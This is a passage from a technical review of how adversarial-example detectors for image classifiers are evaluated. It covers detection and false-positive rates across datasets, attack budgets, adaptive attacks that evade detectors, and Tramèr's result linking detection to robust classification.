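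The premise about the threshold fits the results better. The threshold rose far more from MNIST to CIFAR-10, where clean predictions were much less stable, than from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, where they were about as stable as on CIFAR-10. The second rise was only from 1.14 to 1.21.

Whether attacked images keep up depends on the attack. These are Feature Squeezing's average detection rates, separating FGSM and BIM from the six versions of C&W that Xu and colleagues ran on every dataset:

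| Attacks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and BIM | 99.0% | 37.9% | 53.9% |
| Six versions of C&W | 97.5% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

Detection of C&W didn't fall between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Squeezing usually moved the scores of those attacked images far enough to pass even the higher threshold. For the attacks common to all three datasets, the whole decline came from FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make changes too large for the filters to remove. On MNIST the one-bit filter could remove changes of 0.3, but it was nearly useless on colour photographs, so the final detectors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet relied on gentler filters. The ImageNet detection rates are somewhat inflated because the false-positive rate there was 8.33% instead of about 5%.

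Results for other detectors also show that the conclusion is not a general rule. Dropout uncertainty caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In the earlier comparison with SFAD, LID detected 97% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 77% on MNIST, although its false-positive rate was also higher on CIFAR-10, at 7.30% compared with 0.81%. The Lipschitz-margin detector had fewer false positives on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at every L2 budget tested on both datasets.

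Changing only the classifier can have as large an effect as changing the dataset. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports results for five CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 0.1:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 100% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 100% | 29.7% |
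| VGG16, trained on images with random noise | 99.6% | 11.2% |
| SortNet, built to limit how fast its scores change | 99.0% | 9.3% |
| VGG16, trained on adversarial examples | 94.9% | 7.0% |

Small differences in the detection rate mean little because the two VGG16 classifiers with special training were tested against PGD and the other three against other static attacks. But the false-positive rate of VGG16 fell from 29.5% to 7.0% with training on adversarial examples, below the 9.0% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 reduced the rate from 9.0% to 2.8%. Changing only the architecture from the ordinary VGG16 to ResNet-18 made almost no difference.

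The paper also argues that data complexity is not the main influence on its formal guarantees, because the share of successful attacks they cover did not drop sharply from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. An attack is covered if there is a proof that the paper's second detector had to flag it. Covered attacks made up 62% to 80% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 64% to 80% on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

A detector that compares a classifier's predictions before and after a disturbance will raise more false alarms, or need a higher threshold, when the classifier is unstable on clean images. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are much less stable than MNIST ones, so good results on MNIST are poor evidence that such a detector will work on other datasets. But image size and the number of classes don't determine how stable a classifier is.

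### Small subsets and resized images

Some experiments use only a few ImageNet classes, often ten, because attacks on large photographs are slow. Each of the C&W L∞ attacks took Xu and colleagues more than 200 seconds per photograph. A ten-class subset keeps the large images but removes most of the close alternatives between labels. If the ten classes are easy to tell apart, the classifier will probably be more accurate and more stable, and the threshold can be lower. Ten similar dog breeds would have a very different effect from ten unrelated objects. A result on such a subset is therefore not equivalent to a result on all 1,000 classes.

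A small subset of ImageNet also leaves few clean images for measuring the false-positive rate. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so ten classes provide 500. A measured rate of 1% then means five false alarms, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

Resizing an image changes the attacker's perturbation budget. Suppose an attacker alters a 448×448 photograph and the system shrinks it to 224×224 by averaging 2×2 blocks of pixels. If each pixel changes by +ε or −ε at random, the typical change after averaging is only ε/2. If all four pixels in each block change in the same direction, the full ε remains. A budget of ε on the uploaded file is therefore different from a budget of ε on the classifier's input, and researchers need to report which one they used.

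Researchers may enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 224×224 to use them with a classifier designed for ImageNet. If they do this by repeating each pixel 49 times, each image has as many values as an ImageNet photograph but no new detail. An alteration enlarged in the same way keeps its L∞ size, but its L2 size grows sevenfold.

Researchers often change the classifier along with the dataset for practical reasons. Xu and colleagues chose MobileNet for ImageNet partly because its small size makes experiments easier. They note that a larger network, Inception v3, has the right label in its top five for 93.03% of photographs, compared with 88.25% for MobileNet. If they had used Inception v3, the thresholds, detection rate and false-positive rate could have been different even on the same dataset.

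### Separating image size from everything else

Intermediate datasets help narrow down why results change. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* ran eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, and released the code. SVHN contains 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes. It has the same classes as MNIST, but the images differ in size, colour and background. CIFAR-10 matches SVHN in image size, number of classes and use of colour, but its pictures show different things. Neither comparison isolates the effect of image size, because the classifier's accuracy and stability can also change.

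A cleaner experiment would use the same photographs at several sizes, for example by shrinking every photograph from ten ImageNet classes to 32×32, 64×64, 128×128 and 224×224. This would keep the classes, colours, training images and test images the same at each size. The classifiers should have the same basic design, changed only as the input size requires, and similar accuracy on clean images. Stopping the training of the more accurate ones early could help match their accuracy. Researchers could also measure how many predicted labels for clean images change when a fixed amount of noise is added, since equally accurate classifiers can differ in stability.

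At each image size, the researcher would set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on clean photographs kept out of training, then measure the detection rate and false-positive rate on other photographs. Ten classes have only 500 validation photographs, which would be too few, but the researcher could reserve several thousand of their more than 10,000 training photographs. Every attack should start from the same photographs at all sizes, so that differences between photographs aren't mistaken for effects of size.

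The Lipschitz-margin results showed that no single choice of ε is neutral, so the experiment should compare image sizes at equal L∞ budgets, at equal L2 budgets and at equal attack success rates. If the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate falls as images get larger in all three comparisons, image size is a plausible cause. If it falls in only one, the choice of budget probably explains the drop.

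Shrinking a photograph removes detail as well as pixels, so another test is needed to separate the two effects. The researcher could enlarge the 32×32 versions back to 224×224 and train another classifier on them. These enlarged copies have as many values as the full-size photographs but only the detail of the small ones. Comparing results on the enlarged copies with those on the 32×32 images would show the effect of the number of values, and comparing them with those on the original 224×224 photographs would show the effect of detail.

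## How the strength and choice of attack change the detection rate

A comparison across image sizes has to hold the attack's strength constant, but researchers use "strong" in four senses:

- The attack has a larger budget ε.
- The attack searches better, so it succeeds more often within the same ε.
- The attack makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label.
- The attack fools the classifier with a smaller change.

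An attack can be strong by one measure and weak by another. In the 2017 tests by Xu and colleagues, FGSM and BIM both changed MNIST pixels by up to 0.302, but BIM, which searches in small steps, fooled the classifier 91% of the time, compared with 46% for FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the L2 version of C&W succeeded every time with a third of FGSM's L2 change, and it left the classifier 98% confident in the wrong label. JSMA also succeeded every time when it targeted the next class, but its L2 change was 17 times as large as C&W's and the classifier was only 43% confident.

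### Success rate times miss rate

A larger ε makes the classifier err more often, but it also tends to leave a larger alteration for a detector to find. The undetected success rate takes both effects into account:

undetected success rate = attack success rate × miss rate,

where the miss rate covers successful attacks only.

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, measured the detection rate for AutoAttack at five budgets. They used a detector from *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021). It uses a Fourier transform to split an image into patterns of different fineness, from broad shading to fine texture, and measures the strength of each. A simple trained classifier then separates clean images from attacked ones. The transform of an attacked image is the transform of the original plus that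 of the alteration, so doubling the alteration doubles its contribution to the transform. For BIM on CIFAR-10, Harder and colleagues found nearly all the useful information in the middle frequencies. Either of the two middle bands alone gave an AUC of at least 98%, compared with 54% for the lowest band and 59% for the highest.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for one version of the detector. This version applies the transform to the classifier's inner layers as well as the image (Lorenz and colleagues call this "white-box") and separates the classes with logistic regression. The last column is calculated from the reported F1 and miss rate.

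| ε | Attack success | Miss rate | Undetected success | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 7.33% | 7.33% | 11.0% |
| 2/255 | 94.41% | 14.00% | 13.22% | 19.7% |
| 1/255 | 56.39% | 30.33% | 17.10% | 31.3% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.14% | 40.67% | 9.41% | 43.3% |

An intermediate perturbation budget is worst for the operator. At 8/255, every attack fools the classifier, but the detector catches almost all of them. At 0.5/255, the detector performs close to chance, but fewer than a quarter of the attacks fool the classifier.

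The calculated false-positive rates assume equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and the reported figures are exactly consistent with 300 of each. With 300 attacked images, the difference between 13.22% and 17.10% could easily be due to chance, so the peak could be at 2/255 instead of 1/255. The gap between 17.10% and the figures for the largest and smallest budgets is very unlikely to be due to chance.

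The changing false-positive rate is a bigger problem. A single detector with a fixed threshold would flag about the same share of clean images whatever the attack, so Lorenz and colleagues must have trained a new detector for each budget, or at least reset the threshold. Harder and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each attack. An operator would have to know the attacker's ε in advance to choose the matching detector or threshold.

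If every row had a 2% false-positive rate, the detectors for smaller budgets would need higher thresholds and would miss more adversarial examples. Undetected success could then be from 13% to 94% at 2/255, from 17% to 56% at 1/255 and from 9% to 23% at 0.5/255. The peak in undetected success might well move to a larger budget.

### When the smallest budget is the worst

On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32, the same version of the detector did worst at the smallest perturbation budget, 0.5/255. AutoAttack still fooled the classifier 92.78% of the time at that budget, and its undetected success rate was 18.56%, compared with 0% at 8/255. At 64×64, the undetected success rate reached 36.41%.

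Full-size photographs gave a similar result. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) reported a 96.9% success rate at 0.5/255 and left the reason open. Part of the reason is probably that larger images have more values to change. Changing every value by 0.5/255 gives an L2 change of 0.76 on a 224×224 photograph but only 0.11 on a CIFAR-10 image. In Xu and colleagues' tests on other classifiers, the L2 version of C&W needed an average L2 change of 0.67 on photographs and 0.29 on CIFAR-10 images to reach the next class.

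Half a step is also about the smallest budget that makes sense, because saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds away anything smaller.

The 2021 paper's simpler detector, which transforms only the image itself, had its highest undetected success on ImageNet, 43.6%, at an attack strength of 1/255. Its F1 and miss rate imply that it flagged 56% of attacked photographs and 55% of clean ones, so it did little better than chance, although 43.6% alone could be read as meaning that it stopped more than half of the attacks. Undetected success, like a detection rate, means little without a false-positive rate.

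### A budget is a limit

In the CIFAR-10 table, an attacker who is allowed a budget of 8/255 but uses only 1/255 gets 17.10% of attempts through instead of 2.00%. The real success rate would probably be higher, because a detector trained on changes of 8/255 would be facing much smaller ones. For the best available attack, undetected success against a fixed detector cannot fall as the budget grows. It falls in the table because AutoAttack makes large changes when it has a large budget.

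RobustBench publicly ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, usually at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Lorenz and colleagues call this setting "unrealistically strong", because a simple detector catches nearly all the attacked images, while other attacks succeed as often and are much harder to detect. DeepFool and C&W, which look for small changes, fooled the same CIFAR-10 classifier every time. The detector missed 45.67% and 47.33% of their images, respectively, at a calculated false-positive rate of 45% for both.

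These results are good evidence that AutoAttack at its full budget is too easy a test for a detector. They are weaker evidence against using it to rank classifiers, because a classifier that keeps the right label under every change of up to 8/255 also keeps it under the smaller changes that the detector misses.

In its standard mode, AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to alter successfully. The first is a version of PGD, which probably succeeds on nearly every image when the classifier has no special training, so a detection rate for AutoAttack is then mostly a detection rate for PGD. Lorenz and colleagues (2021) ran the four attacks separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The detector's F1 was 96% and 93% for the two versions of PGD, 75% for Square, which only queries the classifier, and 55% for FAB, which looks for the smallest change. Flagging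 half of all images at random would give an F1 of 50%.

### Failed attacks in the denominator

When ε is small, many attacks fail, and the detection rate depends heavily on whether they count. If a share s of attempts succeed, and the detector flags a share T of the successful attacks and F of the failed ones, then

detection rate over all attempts = s × T + (1 − s) × F.

On MNIST, Feature Squeezing flagged 98.15% of successful attacks and 20.00% of failed ones. Suppose these two rates stay the same while the attack success rate changes:

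| Attack success rate | Detection rate, successful attacks | Detection rate, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 85.5% (as measured) | 98.2% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 59.1% |
| 25% | 98.2% | 39.5% |

If the detection rate includes failed attacks, the detector appears to get much worse as the attack gets weaker, even though it catches the same share of the attacks that fool the classifier.

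Mixing the two conventions also gives a wrong undetected success rate. In the MNIST test, 85.5% of attempts succeeded and the detector missed 1.9% of the successful ones, so 1.6% of all attempts succeeded undetected. Multiplying 85.5% by the miss rate for all attempts, 13.2%, gives 11.3%, which is too high because most of the missed images were failed attacks.

Lorenz and colleagues appear to have used the right miss rate, which is the share of successful attacks that the detector misses. Harder and colleagues kept only successful attacks in their dataset, and the size of Lorenz and colleagues' test sets suggests that they did the same. On small photographs of celebrities' faces, AutoAttack at 0.5/255 succeeded only 10.91% of the time, and the reported miss rates fit a test set of 117 attacked images instead of the usual 300. If failed attacks had been included, there would have been enough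 images for the usual 300.

### Feature Squeezing, attack by attack

Feature Squeezing's overall detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 84.5%, but few individual attacks had a detection rate close to that. The table shows each attack's success rate multiplied by the detector's miss rate for that attack. These products are approximate because the success rates come from all 100 images per attack and the detection rates from about half of them.

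| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Seconds per image | Attack success | Detection rate | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 85% | 20.8% | 67% |
| BIM | 0.2 | 92% | 55.0% | 41% |
| DeepFool | 0.4 | 98% | 77.4% | 22% |
| JSMA, next class | 8.4 | 100% | 83.7% | 16% |
| JSMA, least likely class | 13.6 | 98% | 88.5% | 11% |
| C&W, six versions | 10 to 426 | 100% | 98.1% to 100% | 0% to 2% |

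FGSM is the fastest of these attacks and fails most often, yet it gets past the whole system far more often than any other. The detector caught 10 of only about 48 successful FGSM attacks. The 95% margin on that detection rate is therefore about 11 points either way, but the rate is still far below those for the other attacks.

The overall detection rate weights each attack by its share of the test images, and six of the eleven attacks were versions of C&W. Weighting the five attack families equally would lower the average to about 68%. Leaving out FGSM and BIM would raise it to about 94%, and testing only the three quickest attacks would lower it to 51%. The detector and its false-positive rate of 4.93% would be the same in every case.

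Attackers choose which attack to use, so no mix of attacks in a test set is correct. A detection rate averaged over attacks applies only to the mix tested, and readers need the rate for each attack to know how the detector would do against a different mix.

Harder and colleagues' simpler detector, which uses only the Fourier transform of the image, ranked the same kinds of attack in almost the opposite order of difficulty from Feature Squeezing. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 99.7% for FGSM, 97.8% for BIM, 60.9% for DeepFool and 56.1% for the L2 version of C&W. Their classifier was different and their ε for FGSM and BIM was larger, at 0.03, but the way the detectors work also matters. The Fourier detector is designed to pick up the alteration itself, which is easier when the alteration is large, whereas Feature Squeezing is designed to undo the alteration, which is harder when it is large. A larger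 ε can therefore make an attack easier to detect with one method and harder with another.

### How confidence affects the score

Feature Squeezing also depends on how confident the classifier is in the wrong label. Suppose that squeezing works perfectly, so that the classifier gives the squeezed image's right label a probability of 1. If it gave that label a probability of p before squeezing, the score is

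2 × (1 − p).

If the attack pushes p close to 0, the score is close to 2. If the classifier is evenly split between the right label and one wrong label, the score is about 1, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, so the detector misses the image even though squeezing has completely restored the label.

Xu and colleagues set their attacks to produce confident mistakes where they could, arguing that a system could easily reject unconfident ones. This choice is reasonable, but it also favors their detector. On JSMA images, the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was only 43%, but the detector still caught 83.7% of them, probably because much of the remaining probability was spread over several other classes instead of staying on the right one.

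### Detectors re-tested in 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors, several of which had been tested only against weak attacks. Even with a static C&W attack, they found six of the ten significantly less effective than people had believed. The table shows some of the C&W results from the dataset comparison beside results for weaker attacks.

| Detector | Weaker attacks | Static C&W |
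|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 99% detected | 81% at 28% FPR |
| Li and Li, first stage | 80% at 0% FPR (ImageNet) | 62% at 37% FPR (MNIST) |
| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | 96% at under 1% FPR | 75% detected |
| Two networks trained on attacked images, MNIST | Nearly 100% detected | About 98% detected |

The weaker attacks were FGSM and JSMA, except for Li and Li's detector, which faced L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack.

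Carlini and Wagner don't report the false-positive rate at which Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the simple attacks. If that rate was low, the fall from 99% to 81% understates the change. Carlini and Wagner also found the detector very difficult to train and used the best version they could get. Some of the decline could therefore be due to training, although their version reached 99% on the simple attacks.

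Li and Li's detector rejects an image if any of its stages does, so it wrongly rejects more clean images than its first stage alone. If each stage wrongly rejects 37% of clean images, and the stages err independently, five or six stages reject more than 90%. Carlini and Wagner measured false-positive rates of 92% for the whole detector on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. They had trained it on images made with the C&W attack, so it didn't fail because the attack was unfamiliar, though the change of dataset may have contributed.

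Dropout uncertainty gives the cleanest comparison because the attack changed while the dataset stayed the same. If Carlini and Wagner also kept the same threshold, the false-positive rate stayed below 1% while the miss rate rose from 4% to 25%.

The results for the two trained networks show that a better attack doesn't always lower the detection rate. The networks were trained on C&W images before being tested on that attack, and they also recognised targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones.

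### Training and testing on the same attack

A trained detector has an advantage when the test uses the attack it learned from. Harder and colleagues measured how large this advantage was by training detectors on one attack and testing them on another. These are some of their AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Trained on | Tested on | Mahalanobis | LID | Fourier transform of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 98.8% | 90.8% | 99.7% |
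| BIM | FGSM | 20.0% | 75.1% | 99.8% |
| BIM | BIM | 99.3% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| FGSM | BIM | 100% | 74.3% | 97.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector trained on BIM was nearly perfect against BIM but much worse than chance against FGSM. Reversing its score would fix the FGSM result but ruin the BIM result. Training on FGSM instead gave excellent results on both attacks.

The Fourier detector's performance hardly changed, which is good evidence that FGSM and BIM leave similar traces in the image. But Harder and colleagues swapped attacks only within two groups (FGSM, BIM and PGD; DeepFool and C&W), so they didn't test a detector trained on FGSM against C&W. Even within the second group, one of their detectors that uses inner layers had an AUC of 80.3% on DeepFool when trained on DeepFool, but 33.1% when trained on C&W.

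An evaluation that trains a new detector for every row of a results table measures how well the method can learn each attack. An operator with a single detector needs to know how well it detects the attack in every row, including attacks it wasn't trained on.

### Counting an image only when every attack on it is caught

An average over attacks can hide the one that gets through. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, proposed a stricter count for each norm and budget:

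1. Run a collection of attacks on every clean image.
2. Discard the attempts that don't fool the classifier.
3. Count the image as detected if the detector flags every remaining version of it, and as missed if even one version passes.
4. Measure the false-positive rate on the clean images as usual.

If 12 attacks on an image succeed and the detector has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, it has a 54% chance of catching all 12. In practice, detection results for attacked versions of the same image are correlated, so the drop from 95% is usually smaller.

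The attacks include FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W, with up to four objectives, which are the quantities an attack is designed to increase. The usual objective is the classifier's error. Two others measure how far the predictions have moved from those for the original image, and the fourth, Gini impurity, measures how uncertain the classifier is.

The table gives false-positive rates at a 95% detection rate on CIFAR-10, averaged over the L∞ attacks. NSS uses statistical regularities of natural photographs, and KD-BU combines kernel density with dropout uncertainty.

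| Detector | Usual objective only | MEAD |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 40.1% | 62.0% |
| MagNet | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| LID | 56.8% | 90.8% |
| Feature Squeezing | 60.1% | 81.1% |
| KD-BU | 92.1% | 96.9% |

NSS ranks first with the usual objective, but under MEAD MagNet ranks first and LID falls behind Feature Squeezing. MagNet hardly changes because its results were similar for all four objectives, whereas LID's false-positive rate ranged from 51.4% for its easiest objective to 79.7% for its hardest. On CIFAR-10, the five detectors' MEAD false-positive rates, averaged over all the groups of attacks, were between 66% and 95%, so none would be usable at that detection rate.

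Feature Squeezing performed especially poorly against attacks that used the Gini objective. For L1 attacks, its false-positive rate was 25.1% with the usual objective and 67.6% with Gini. This is consistent with the calculation about confidence, because the Gini objective pushes images to where the classifier is most uncertain.

The MEAD figure for those L1 attacks was 64.8%, slightly better than for Gini alone. MEAD can give a better result than a single attack because its denominator includes more images. The Gini test leaves out any image on which the Gini attack fails. MEAD still counts that image if another attack succeeds, and the detector gets credit if it catches all the successful versions.

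MEAD, the method of Granese and colleagues, suits cases where an attacker can try every attack and needs only one to succeed. It is too pessimistic if being flagged has consequences, because an attacker whose first attempts are detected may not get to try the rest. The result also depends on how many attacks are in the collection. Granese and colleagues note that L∞ attacks look hardest to detect partly because they tested several kinds at the same L∞ budget, but usually only one kind at each budget in the other norms. MEAD figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same attacks.

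The averages are hard to interpret because they combine very different budgets. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, the L∞ budgets on CIFAR-10 run from 0.0315, about the usual 8/255, to 0.5, half the range from black to white. These detectors generally recognised large changes more easily, so an average over all the budgets may overstate the detection rate at the usual one. The three trained detectors, NSS, LID and KD-BU, learned only from PGD at about 8/255. This restriction is realistic, but it puts them at a disadvantage against the two detectors that need no attacked images. The experiments also cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in all of them the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

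## Detection rates when the attacker knows the detector

The attacks in the MEAD experiments are not designed to evade the detector. The detection rate can be far lower against an adaptive attack, which is designed to evade it.

Suppose a detector would flag 99% of all the adversarial examples within ε of a photograph. It catches 99% of those that a static attack picks at random, but an attacker who searches for one of the other 1% and finds it will always evade detection. The 99% therefore estimates the detection rate for one attack, and the rate can be much lower for others. Results from static and adaptive attacks set only an upper limit on the worst-case detection rate, because someone may later find a better attack. Only a mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum.

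### The re-tests of 2017 and 2020

After their static tests, Carlini and Wagner attacked the same ten detectors directly. Five of the detectors made the classifier no harder to fool, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Many of these results are distances rather than detection rates. They compare the size of the change the attacker needed to get past both the classifier and the detector with the size needed to fool the classifier alone.

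| Detector | Dataset | Average L2 change, classifier alone | Average L2 change, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The first two detectors caught about 98% of static attacks, but the adaptive attack evaded them every time with changes only 10% to 13% larger. Evading Metzen and colleagues' detector took changes 34% larger, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. Kernel density did better because evading it took an alteration of 3.81, which people begin to notice.

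Keeping the trained detector secret hardly helped. An attacker who trained a copy of the first detector on different images succeeded in 98% of attempts, the same share as without any detector, and needed changes only 4% larger.

Adaptive tests can also make a detector look better than it is. The first adaptive attack on dropout uncertainty failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then defeated it with a different attack.

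In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but stronger ones got past all thirteen defences. Five of these defences flag suspicious inputs:

| Defence | Outcome of the re-test |
|---|---|
| The Odds Are Odd: compares the classifier's scores with and without added noise | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 |
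| Generative classifiers that reject inputs with unusual class scores | 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training: one detector per class | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 30% to 11% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength: tests how easily the label changes | Under 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no attacked images flagged |
| Temporal Dependency: compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | Every attack succeeded, with small changes |

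The researchers behind twelve of the thirteen papers confirmed the results.

### Feature Squeezing's adaptive test

Xu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack against their own detector, Feature Squeezing, on MNIST. The untargeted version got past the whole system 68% of the time when the size of the change was unlimited, and 1% of the time when no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

There is a case for the limit, since 0.3 is the usual L∞ budget for MNIST and an attacker with no limit could draw another digit. But Xu and colleagues didn't impose it on their static attacks. In six of the ten, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.66 or more, so the detection rate of 98.15% comes largely from attacks that the limit would exclude. The limit also rules out attacks that change a few pixels a lot, even though these can leave a digit easy to read. A fair comparison would use the same norm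 and limit for static and adaptive attacks. The result at 0.3 shows only that this particular attack usually failed.

### One error rate for classifier and detector

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a single error rate for a classifier and its detector together. An image x with the correct label y counts as an error if either of these is true:

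- The system flags the unaltered x or gives it a wrong label.
- Some altered image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε gets a wrong label and no flag.

Robust error with detection is the share of images that count as errors, and robust accuracy with detection is one minus this share. MEAD also counts an image as missed if one altered version goes undetected, but it checks only a list of attacks, while robust error covers every possible change within ε.

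Nobody can check every change to a photograph, but a published operating point gives a limit:

robust error ≤ false-positive rate + miss rate + error rate on clean images.

The miss rate here has to be the worst-case rate. The sum may count an image twice, for example if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it, so the true robust error can be lower than the sum.

Robust error adds the false-positive rate and the miss rate, so it can't show which is high. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate and a 20% miss rate has the same sum as one with the rates reversed. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the first wrongly flags about 10 clean images per 1,000 inputs and the second about 200. Robust error also counts a flagged attack as a success for the defence, even though the system gives no label.

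### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved that a detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier has no option to reject an image, and it handles an input z as follows:

1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it flags z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it doesn't flag.
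3. Return the label of the image found. If there is none, return a random label.

The proof needs three premises. First, the original system must be robust to every change up to ε, not just to the attacks in a test. Second, the distance must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. L0, L2 and L∞ all obey it. Third, the search in step 2 must be exhaustive, however long it takes.

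Suppose the system is robust at ε on a clean image x with label y, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to get z. If the system gives z a label, that label must be y, because z is within ε of x. If it flags z, the search will find at least one unflagged image, because x is unflagged and within ε/2 of z. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system's robustness at ε means that image's label must also be y. The classifier therefore returns y in every case, and its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the original system's at ε.

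The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can flag any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. If an altered image within ε of x got a wrong label and no flag, the point halfway between them would have the same wrong label. But that point is within ε/2 of x, so the robust classifier labels it correctly, and no such altered image can exist. The argument needs a halfway point, which exists for L2 and L∞ when pixel values are continuous. This detector can flag many clean images, because it flags every one on which the classifier isn't robust.

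### Checking published claims

Tramèr's result lets readers compare a detector with ordinary classifiers. For example, claiming 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent, apart from running time, to claiming a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr knew of, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255, so readers should be equally sceptical of both claims.

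For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector had a 20% false-positive rate, a 19% miss rate and a 5% error rate on clean images, for an L2 budget of 4. These add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. By the conversion, this implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, but the most robust known classifier reached 10% at that budget. The attack Raghuram and colleagues used was adaptive but probably too weak.

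Tramèr made this comparison for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one available. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Dataset | ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2, 2022 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 (L∞) | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | 81% | 59% |
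| The Odds Are Odd | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 66% | 79% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | 67% | 54% |

A new detector should face the best classifiers of its own time, and not the values in the last column.

Passing this check proves little. The Odds Are Odd passed it, although the 2020 re-test had already reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The Feature Squeezing result is hard to reproduce. The published false-positive rate of 8.33%, miss rate of 14.06% and clean error of 31.64% give a robust accuracy of at least 46%, below the best classifier's 54%. Using top-5 accuracy on clean images would raise that figure to 66%, so a different accuracy measure may explain the gap.

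Most of the 14 papers had tested only static attacks, and Tramèr treated their miss rates as if they were worst-case rates. The comparison therefore shows what the measured rates would imply if they held for every attack, not that they were wrong.

The main objection is that the implied classifier may be far too slow to use. The search in step 2 has no known efficient solution for a neural network, and perhaps a slow classifier could be much more robust than the fast ones people have built. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether it could, but replies that a shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but not on new ones.

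Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two between the detector's and classifier's perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

### Adaptive results at a fixed false-positive rate

Adaptive results need a false-positive rate just as static ones do. *A Few Large Shifts* gives adaptive results at stated rates. Its detector, RLT, looks for inconsistencies between the layers of the classifier and for predictions that change too easily when the image is slightly transformed. The paper compares RLT with several older detectors, including:

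- BEYOND, which uses a separate network to check whether altered copies of an image stay similar
- DLA, which analyses the classifier's layers
- SPAM, which borrows methods for finding messages hidden in images.

The table shows the share of attack attempts on CIFAR-10 that failed to get past the whole system. It covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The last row is calculated for a detector that flags images at random, assuming every attack fools the classifier.

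| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | ε = 0.01, 50% FPR | ε = 8/255, 5% FPR | ε = 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 28.2% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Random flagging | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |

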